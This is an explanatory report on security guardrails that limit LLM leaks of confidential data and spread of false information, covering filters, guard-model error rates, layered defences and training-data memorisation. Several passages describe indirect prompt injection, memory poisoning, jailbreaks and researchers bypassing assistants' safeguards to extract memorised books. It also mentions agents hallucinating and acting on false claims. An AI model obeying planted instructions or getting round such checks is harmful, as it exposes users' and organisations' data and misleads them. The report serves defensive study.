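# Security guardrails against leaks of confidential data and the spread of false information by large language models

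## How an LLM deployment works and where guardrails sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents and draft messages. Organisations now connect such models to their own files, to the web and to tools that send email or change records, which makes the models more useful but also creates new ways for them to do harm. A model can disclose confidential data and state or pass on false information. Guardrails are the checks and restrictions that an organisation places on a deployed model to limit what it may read, say or do.

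Confidential data is information whose owner restricts who may see it or for what purpose. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, includes personal details, health and financial records, business documents, legal papers and security credentials in *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*. The same information can be confidential for one reader and not for another. For example, the payroll office may read a salary list but the sales team may not, so whether an answer containing those salaries is a leak depends on who receives it.

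False information is any untrue statement presented as fact. Misinformation is false information given by mistake, as when an assistant finds an old policy document and quotes last year's refund period. Disinformation is deliberate, as when a shop owner has a chatbot write fake customer reviews. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model produces without being asked to, such as a reference to a contract clause that does not exist. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* uses "misinformation" more loosely, for any false or misleading output that appears credible, and treats hallucination as a major cause but not the only one.

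Internal threats originate inside the deployment, in the model, its settings, its permissions or the organisation's own staff. An example is a folder of personnel files that someone accidentally left open to the whole company. External threats come from hostile users, or from people who control text that the model will read or train on, such as a stranger who edits a public web page that the assistant later looks up. Many incidents require both kinds of threat. For example, the stranger's text can expose the personnel files through a salesperson's assistant only because someone left the folder open.

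### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to email Mike an update on a project. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses a nearly identical request to show how an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools) can go wrong. Most of the information that could leak or mislead is already present before the assistant sends the email.

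The software first adds the **system prompt**, which contains the operator's standing instructions, to the context, meaning all the text the model can use when it writes an answer. The system prompt often also includes tool descriptions and internal policy text, and operators sometimes unwisely include a password. OWASP now calls this material hidden context and, according to the trade publication SC Media, advises developers to assume that outsiders could discover all of it and to keep credentials out. Any error in the system prompt, such as an outdated price, goes into every conversation.

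**User message.** The employee's own text comes next. People paste contracts and customer records into prompts, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that such data can surface later through sharing or logs. The message can also lead to false answers. If an employee asks about a cancelled project as though it were still active, the model may build its answer on that mistake. Ambiguous prompts are another cause of misinformation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

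**Retrieved documents.** The assistant now looks for the project's files. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Microsoft's office software, this step searches the user's emails, chats and documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this grounding and limits it to what the signed-in user has permission to open. Copilot can therefore fetch any file the employee can open, including files that nobody meant to share. An abandoned draft with wrong figures can enter the prompt in the same way as the final version, and so can a web page written to deceive. The search index is another weak point. SC Media reports that when one system serves several customers, an attacker may be able to infer things about another customer's documents even though the login controls work.

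**Stored memory.** Copilot keeps each prompt and answer in a chat history that the user can review and delete. Many agents also save preferences or facts from earlier tasks. Confidential details can therefore remain after a task ends, which is why Díaz and colleagues want memory strictly isolated between users, and possibly between different contexts for the same user. They also describe how an agent can summarise a malicious document, save a false line from it as a "fact", and use that line in later, unrelated work.

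**The model's weights.** All these pieces reach the model as one combined input. The weights, the numbers adjusted in training, determine what it writes next. They can hold confidential data, because models memorise some of the text they train on. They also produce hallucinations when the model fills gaps in its training data with statistically likely wording. Díaz and colleagues note that LLM architectures do not rigorously separate the operator's and user's instructions from untrusted text elsewhere in the prompt. The model can therefore treat a sentence in a retrieved email as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

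**Tool calls.** The assistant picks an address and calls the email tool. If it picks the wrong Mike, it sends sensitive project details to someone with no right to see them, even without an attacker. A false statement also does more harm once it leads to an action. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security vendor Invicti gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant hallucinates a software vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

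**The answer.** Finally, the text goes back to the employee's screen. It may repeat anything in the context, true or not. According to Microsoft, Copilot reviews the model's response for security, compliance and privacy before showing it. It also attaches citations that the user can check. Displaying an answer can itself leak data, since a browser that loads an image from an address the model wrote may send data to whoever owns that address. A record of the exchange usually remains, because auditors need to see inputs, tool calls and outputs. This log is another copy of the confidential material and needs its own protection.

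### Where a guardrail can act

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. Their survey of the same year, *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, places guardrails between the user and the model. This definition fits filters well but leaves out permissions and training, which provide much of the protection for confidential data. A broader definition that includes them is therefore more useful.

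Guardrails can first be added during training, when developers can remove confidential text from the data or tune the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. Dong and colleagues note that such tuning is expensive and may be impossible when the model is closed, which leaves most companies to work with whatever the supplier has done. Companies do control access to their data. Before anyone enters a prompt, their administrators decide which files the assistant can reach.

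Other guardrails act while a request is running. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a software library for building guardrails, sorts them by position. Input guardrails check the user's message, and can mask personal details or detect attempts to talk the model out of its rules. Retrieval guardrails filter the documents that a search returns. Tool guardrails check the model's tool calls before they run and the results that come back. Output guardrails check the finished answer, and can remove sensitive data or compare its claims with a source. NVIDIA also lists guardrails that steer a conversation over several turns, but describes input and output checks as the most common.

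The last guardrail is monitoring, which uses logs and alerts to help a security team notice that an assistant has started to read unusual files or that one account is producing propaganda in bulk. The team can then prevent it from happening again, but cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

### Estimates and fixed rules

Some of these guardrails are probabilistic and others are deterministic, terms Microsoft (2025) uses to describe its defences against indirect prompt injection. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft's example is Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks that flags similar text. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. File permissions are deterministic because an assistant without access to a document cannot reveal its contents, however the prompt is worded.

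Classifiers miss some harmful items and block some harmless ones. The share of harmless items they block is the false positive rate. Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers. According to the survey by Dong and colleagues, its reliability is not guaranteed because its verdicts depend on how well it interprets the categories it receives.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but in 2025 it still described the deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research problem. Fixed rules also take little account of context compared with classifiers. A rule that lets the assistant write only to colleagues will not stop it from writing to the wrong colleague, and a wrongly set permission repeats the same mistake every time. Microsoft and Google Cloud therefore both advise combining the two kinds of defence, and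 Microsoft adds human approval for risky actions as the last line of defence.

The distinction matters more for false information than for leaks, because an administrator can specify in advance who may open a file but not which sentences will be true. A fixed rule can confine an assistant to approved documents or reject any answer that lacks a citation, but a person or another model still has to check whether the cited document supports the claim. It is therefore reasonable to expect firmer guarantees against leaks than against falsehoods.

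### Why the two harms belong together

Leaks and falsehoods pass through the same parts of a deployment, and the same attack sometimes produces both. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes how instructions hidden in documents and web pages can alter a summary, introduce bias or trigger actions the user never wanted. An outsider who can make an assistant leak a file can often make it misreport the file's contents instead.

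Measures against misinformation can also increase the risk of leaks. OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative and current sources, but each source an operator connects is another from which the assistant can leak data. According to Microsoft, when Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat uses web search, for example, it sends a few words generated from the prompt to Bing, whose data centres lie outside the boundary of the Microsoft 365 service. The system doesn't identify the user or the organisation to Bing. This helps, but if an employee asks about a firm that their employer secretly plans to buy, the search words may still reveal the plan.

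Protecting confidential data can also lead a model to produce false information. If an operator strips names and figures from documents, or withdraws access to them, the model may hallucinate by filling the gaps with likely wording. Dong and colleagues observe more generally that the requirements on a guardrail can conflict. A test that counts only prevented leaks will miss errors caused by the guardrail.

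### The routes and their OWASP names

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications gives security teams a shared vocabulary for these problems. In the current edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August 2026, prompt injection is still first and sensitive information disclosure is second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. The remaining risks, in order, are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search layer behind retrieval and memory), and improper output handling.

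Earlier editions of the OWASP top ten relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also drew 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. According to Invicti, these incidents made up a quarter of the weighting and the practitioners' vote made up the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams defending heavily against it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if the attack were simply rarer. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, while the incidents put it near the top, the widest gap on the list. Its final position, seventh, depends a good deal on the weighting.

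Set beside these categories, the main routes to a leak or a falsehood look like this:

| Route | Threat | Main guardrails | Closest OWASP 2026 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks the model into revealing restricted material | External | Filters on prompts and answers; no secrets in the system prompt | Prompt injection; hidden context exposure |
| The model reproduces confidential text from its training | Internal | Cleaning of training data; differential privacy (a mathematical limit on the influence of any one training example); output filters | Sensitive information disclosure |
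| Staff paste confidential data into an assistant | Internal | Data loss prevention (software that recognises such data and stops it from leaving) | Sensitive information disclosure |
| The assistant retrieves files that the user should not have been able to open | Internal | Access rights | Sensitive information disclosure |
| The assistant shares too much, or with the wrong person, without any attack | Internal | Limits on tools; human approval before sending | Sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency |
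| Hidden instructions make the assistant send data out | External | Information-flow control (labels that restrict where data may move); limits on tools and links | Prompt injection; excessive agency; improper output handling |
| The model makes up a statement | Internal | Grounding in sources; checks of the answer against them | Misinformation |
| Someone plants falsehoods in training data or search results | External | Vetting of training data and sources; retrieval filters | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
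| A user asks for disinformation | External | Training to refuse; filters; monitoring of accounts | No category of its own |

The labels indicate where the cause lies, but an outsider may still exploit an internal weakness, for example by extracting memorised text from a model. Disinformation on request probably lacks a category because the list covers application failures. When a user requests propaganda and receives it, the application has worked as instructed, and the harm falls on the people who read the result.

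## Filters that screen prompts and answers

The guard models that classify prompts and answers are usually language models, often much smaller than the one they protect. Because their classifications are estimates, the operator has to decide how many missed attacks and how many wrongly blocked messages to accept.

### From text to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for someone else's balance. The software gives the guard model the customer's message and a written policy, typically a list of forbidden categories with a short definition of each. The guard model produces a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a policy breach is more likely.

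*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) explains how a language model can score how likely a message is to be unsafe. The guard model always starts its reply with either "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks a word, it computes a raw number for each, s for "safe" and u for "unsafe", which the software converts into the probability p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)). The system treats the message as unsafe if p reaches a threshold set by the operator. The presets are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so a message with a score of 0.4 is treated as unsafe only at the 0.3 setting. Operators can lower the threshold without changing the guard model, which catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

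The simplest response to a high score is to block the message and show a refusal. The system can also rewrite the text, for example by masking an account number. Guardrails AI, an open-source library that Dong and colleagues describe, writes a corrective prompt when an answer fails a check, has the main model try again and checks the new answer. The system can also escalate the message to a stronger classifier or to a person.

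Checking answers is harder because most assistants display them word by word. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a filter that predicts after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the filter's score crosses a threshold, but the user may already have read the text shown before that point. Errors in the surrounding software can also weaken a filter. In one of their trials, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar flaw in a guardrail that counted any verdict that was cut short as "harmless". Attacks tended to cut its verdicts short, and its detection rate fell to 55%.

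### Rules, trained classifiers and written policies

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library, lets developers program the paths a conversation may take. According to Dong and colleagues, it converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar stored examples and follows the path attached to them. It may call a language model three times in one turn, to identify what the user wants, to choose the next step and to write the reply. The rules are therefore not entirely rigid, since they depend on a similarity search and on how a model interprets the request. Operators can also list types of personal data to look for, and an example in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* covers names, email addresses and card numbers in prompts. Dong and colleagues compared six tools in 2024 and credited only NeMo Guardrails with protecting privacy.

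Rules that only match words and patterns need little compute and are predictable, but they work poorly on ordinary prose. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested such a matcher on prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. It caught 3.5% of the injections and flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts about security topics. Pattern rules work better on tool calls, which have a more regular form. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that a set of 174 rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions an agent proposed. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud services.

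Trained classifiers such as Llama Guard learn from labelled examples. Meta built the first version on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Developers can change its list of categories without retraining it, but the original training still limits what it can do. Shire and Kim tested a later, smaller version, Llama Guard 3-1B, on detecting prompt injections, and it caught 42% of them.

More recent guard models rely more on the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that reason through the developer's own policy each time they classify a text. A hospital could add a rule about patient details and have it apply the same day. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that cost and delay can make it impractical to run the models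 on every message. The delay comes largely from the reasoning. *LPG* (2026) found that guardrails that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower.

Several 2026 systems aim to apply new or edited policies without a long delay. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score of 88.2 for its 4-billion-parameter model on policies that were not in its training data, against 88.8 for a much larger general model. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. *Jev-Guard* (2026) stores its policies, including privacy rules, in a tree that administrators can edit. The model finds the branch that applies and then classifies the text under it, taking 240 milliseconds on average. It classified 93.7% of 7,033 test cases correctly and chose the right branch in 93.1%. These results come from the developers' own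 tests, and a company's private rules may be vaguer than the policies tested.

The policy also affects how to read any benchmark. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, treats borderline content as unsafe in its strict mode and as safe in its loose mode. Wang and Li report that its largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test set, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat. The people who labelled the two sets evidently used different thresholds for harm, so a high score is useful to a company only if the benchmark's definition of harm is similar to its own.

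### Rare attacks and false alarms

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other messages.

| | Attacks | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Only 8.7% of the blocked messages are attacks, because even a small false positive rate blocks many of the 999,000 harmless messages, and there are only 1,000 attacks to catch. Catching every attack would raise the share to just 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 48.7%.

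The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 above 98 on ordinary test data, but its alarms were less reliable when attacks were rarer. When one message in ten was an attack, 89% of its alarms were correct, compared with 7% when one in a thousand was. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns impersonation, suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. An office assistant, for example, might apply the most sensitive filter only before sending a file outside the company.

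A detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it screens. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect ranking. When attacks made up 2% of cases, this detector still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

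People who write about security professionally produce many harmless prompts that a filter may wrongly block. Shire and Kim found that their best detector blocked 31% of the harmless, security-related prompts they took from public collections. They stress that they chose difficult prompts, so the figure does not predict the error rate of a normal deployment. Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector gave many of these prompts scores above 0.9. Retraining on 419 harmless prompts that resemble malicious ones cut the error rate on similar, specially written prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. A vendor that tests only on prompts like those it trained on could easily miss these remaining errors.

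Small tests can also hide false positives. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* evaluates guardrails on 150 attacks and 150 harmless messages. No model with at least 3 billion parameters raised a false alarm at the default threshold, but with so few messages the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. In the example above, that would mean almost 24,000 wrongly blocked messages. When the thresholds allowed 1% false positives, three of the five larger models built for quick decisions caught between 96% and 99% of the attacks, and the other two caught about 80%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate separately for each family of attack, because an average can conceal a family that the filter almost never catches. It also recommends checking the false positive rate on traffic like that of the real deployment.

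### Comparisons of guardrails on the market

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that no guardrail can minimise missed harm, wrongly blocked content and delay at once. They tested commercial services, open models and general chatbots acting as moderators on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts. The table gives some of the guardrails' F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and their average delay on the attack sets.

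| Guardrail | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | Everyday prompts | Harmful requests (SAGE) | Long attack prompts | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.773 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.819 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.835 | 0.432 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.897 | 0.494 | 0.96 |
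| NeMo Guardrails | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.978 | 0.840 | 0.69 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.769 | 8.59 |

Filters need to be tested on both attacks and harmless prompts, because a filter that blocks almost nothing also raises almost no false alarms. Azure, for example, had near-perfect scores on harmless prompts but scored only 0.010 on SAGE. Bedrock did well on SAGE but poorly on one set of everyday prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accurate on most attacks even without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped mainly with long attack prompts, raising its score from 0.546 to 0.769, but it lengthened the average check from 2.2 seconds to 8.6, which is too long for most conversations.

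The ranking warrants some caution because the research team works for Enkrypt AI, whose product has the best mix of speed and accuracy in the table. Several team members had built SAGE, and the team assembled the long attack prompts on which Enkrypt AI scored a perfect 1.000. The trade-offs the team found are more convincing than the order of the products. The models it tested are now old.

Wang and Li also tested their own product, OpenGuardrails, which compresses a 14-billion-parameter model to a size equivalent to 3.3 billion. It handles 119 languages and answers 95% of requests within 275 milliseconds. Operators can choose the forbidden categories and the threshold for each request. On English prompts, OpenGuardrails had an average F1 of 87.1, against 85.1 for the next best guard model. On English answers it led by 88.5 to 80.5, but the lead shrinks to about two points without one of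 the four test sets, where it scored 95.4 and no rival passed 71. None of these scores measures protection against leaks, because a separate tool finds and masks sensitive data.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison using more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its safety training. When checking both prompts and answers, Llama Guard 4 detected 69% to 73% of the attacks, depending on the model it protected, OpenAI Moderation detected 33% to 40%, and the researchers' own system detected 93% to 94%. Llama Guard 4's results on individual attack types ranged from 49% to 100%, so a buyer who tested it on a single type could misjudge its overall performance. The researchers chose protected models with weak built-in safeguards, which isolates the filter's contribution but makes the whole deployment look less safe than a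 current one would be.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that it runs on a widely used model. The classifiers are based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write both allowed and forbidden requests and answers, then varied them through translation, paraphrase and known attack styles. They used this synthetic text to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and added many harmless examples to limit false alarms.

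According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues report that 405 invited participants found none in more than 3,000 hours, though the prototype they attacked refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Anthropic later reported that one universal jailbreak was found in a bounty programme.

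*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges each answer together with the prompt that produced it. This makes disguised answers easier to recognise. To save computation, a very small classifier called a probe first examines the internal calculations that the main model performs anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low without annoying users.

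In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, and Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%. That is 500 flags per million messages, compared with the 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The previous generation had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate almost four times as high. The improvement is probably real, but the new rate is based on a single discovery, and two more would have removed most of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version.

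All these results concern information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not build the classifiers to stop leaks or falsehoods, and they may not work as well for those purposes. A weapons recipe is forbidden for every reader, but some people are allowed to see a salary list, and a filter cannot identify them from the list's wording. A false sentence can also be worded just like a true one. The design could still be useful where a company can describe forbidden content in general terms, such as details of an unannounced product, but it would have to be tested separately for that use.

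### Combining filters

Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025) only if their errors are independent. If the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, 3% of all attacks get through both, which is twelve times as many.

Yang's measurements come close to this second case. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous agent actions. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. Pairing one judge with the 174 pattern rules reduced the joint misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap came from a shared blind spot and how much from actions that were hard to recognise. Either way, a second filter adds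 most when it works differently from the first.

Other studies support this, although they measure different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. Using two excellent guard models together may therefore add less protection than a buyer expects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores overlapped less with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores overlapped with each other. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), four of seven stacked safeguards let through the protected model's own response to nearly every adversarial prompt.

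Improving one filter does not always improve the combination. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer on its own missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but a stack that already had three judges caught no additional ones. Combining filters can also increase false alarms. Two independent filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages will together block almost 2%, or nearly 20,000 per million. An operator should therefore measure how many attacks the whole stack misses and how many harmless messages it blocks before adding another layer.

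### Attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates above come from fixed collections of attacks, while a real attacker can change approach after each failure. Researchers reported in October 2025 that published defences that had done well on fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, explains that someone who knows which defence is in place can look for its particular weaknesses. The agreement Yang found between prediction and measurement is limited in the same way, because nobody was trying to defeat the rules and the judge at once.

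Defenders layer several different mechanisms that an attacker has to get past, and they monitor the system. Chang and colleagues' system adds a prompt to a store of known attacks when the filter on answers catches an attack that the filter on prompts missed. The store began empty, and the system's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. This works only for attacks that some part of the system notices. Operators also need to know what their filters miss, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that the share of messages a filter blocks is not an error rate. A sudden rise in blocks could mean an attack, a faulty update or a new group of customers. To find out, someone has to check a sample of blocked and allowed messages by hand. Because logs can leak too, *Persona Guardrail* keeps raw prompts out of its routine records and restricts access to the samples.

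Attackers take longer to adapt to a filter if the operator slows or suspends accounts after repeated flags. The one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's new system took 30 hours to find, and such limits would lengthen that kind of search, although a determined attacker can open more accounts. A security trainer whose ordinary questions resemble attacks may set off false alarms every day, so human review before suspension is safer than an automatic ban.

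## Memorised training data

A language model can memorise parts of its training text by storing them in its weights, and filters on prompts and answers do not remove them. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that text. If a company trains a model on a salary list, the model can reveal the salaries to someone who has no access to the file, even after the company has deleted the file.

### Why models store text word for word

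A model in training can predict most prose from general patterns, but no pattern predicts the digits of a phone number, so the model can reliably get them right only by storing them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique text, duplicates, larger models and longer prompts as factors that can increase measured memorisation. According to the paper, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could reproduce people's contact details.

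A passage with unusual wording can still occur many times in the training data, such as a private phone number at the foot of thousands of emails. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* that models seldom memorise passages with few copies, and that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies. Larger models memorise more, and do so earlier in training.

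Models also tend to forget more of the text they see early in training than the text they see late. This is a concern for companies that fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own records, because the model sees those records last. In the research that Xiong and colleagues review, fine-tuning only a model's output layer carried the highest risk of memorisation, while training small added modules called adapters carried less. A model that memorised code during fine-tuning mostly retained it after later training on human feedback.

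### Measuring memorisation

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a known training passage, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Google also counts near matches, in which the model's continuation differs from the original by at most 10%. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), near matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test that counted only exact matches would have missed most of the memorised text. Gemma 3 still memorised much less than Google's earlier models.

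Shorter matches are less reliable evidence of memorisation because a good model can often guess a few words. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written after that data ended. When the model had to produce 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the test's false positive rate on unseen passages was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been guesswork. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single unseen passage behind the 0.04% overlapped with the training data.

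Cooper and colleagues propose two conditions for calling a passage extractable. The model must be more likely to produce it than comparable text it has never seen, and must produce it within a realistic number of attempts. If the probability of producing the passage is p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing a passage in one attempt, a 95% chance of extracting it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which nobody could make. One study tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for both memorisation and extractability on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author, which the model had not seen in training, as a comparison. The model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. The smaller figure is a better guide to the immediate risk of a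 leak, although a different way of prompting might extract more.

The 50-token standard suits books better than secrets such as passwords and card numbers, which take far fewer tokens. A model could therefore leak a secret without failing the test. An auditor could instead check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a real card number than to invented ones of the same form, which is also a comparison with unseen text.

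### What models reproduce unasked

Giving a model the start of a training document shows what an attacker might extract, but ordinary users rarely type such text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) introduce PropMe, which compares what a model can be made to reproduce with what it reproduces without an attack. They tested three models whose training data is public: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (Comma trained further on mostly Danish text) and OLMo 3 (32 billion parameters). They checked DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish data, making four comparisons in all.

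Each model generated text in five settings: with no prompt, a single common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence from an unseen source that resembled its training data, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. The researchers removed any test sentence that appeared in the training data, then searched all of that data for matches with the models' output.

The models reproduced 4 to 57 times as much near-verbatim text when prompted with training prefixes as when prompted with the sentences. After a prefix, 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens, compared with 1.4% to 2.8% after a related sentence and 0.4% to 0.9% after an everyday one. With no prompt, however, the models reproduced about as much as with prefixes, or more, in three of the four comparisons. OLMo 3 produced a long match in 41.4% of its unprompted outputs. In the fourth comparison, DFM Decoder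 reproduced little of its English data because it mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

Most of the unprompted text was duplicated boilerplate, such as software licences, coding exercises and formulaic notices from old newspapers. This is less sensitive than private correspondence. But Comma and DFM Decoder also reproduced passages that occurred only once in the data, at rates similar to those seen when the models were prompted with prefixes, so removing every duplicate would not have eliminated the problem.

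A deployed assistant nearly always responds to a system prompt and a user's question, so the results for sentences are probably closer to normal use. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 long matches in a million answers, though many would be harmless text such as Bible passages. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, and they warn that this training could raise or lower the rates.

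Commercial assistants have had that training and also have filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

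Newer models have replaced all four. The results are also a poor guide to how much private text a model holds, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many more times than a company memo. They do show that refusals and filters can fail to stop a model from reproducing text it has memorised, which makes the choice of training data important.

### Removing text before training

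Duplicates are common in training data. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an analysis of four widely used datasets, in which up to 19.4% of the data was exact duplicates and up to 13.6% near duplicates. That analysis comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which also compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the original and deduplicated versions of a large collection of web pages. The models trained on deduplicated data produced about a tenth as much memorised text.

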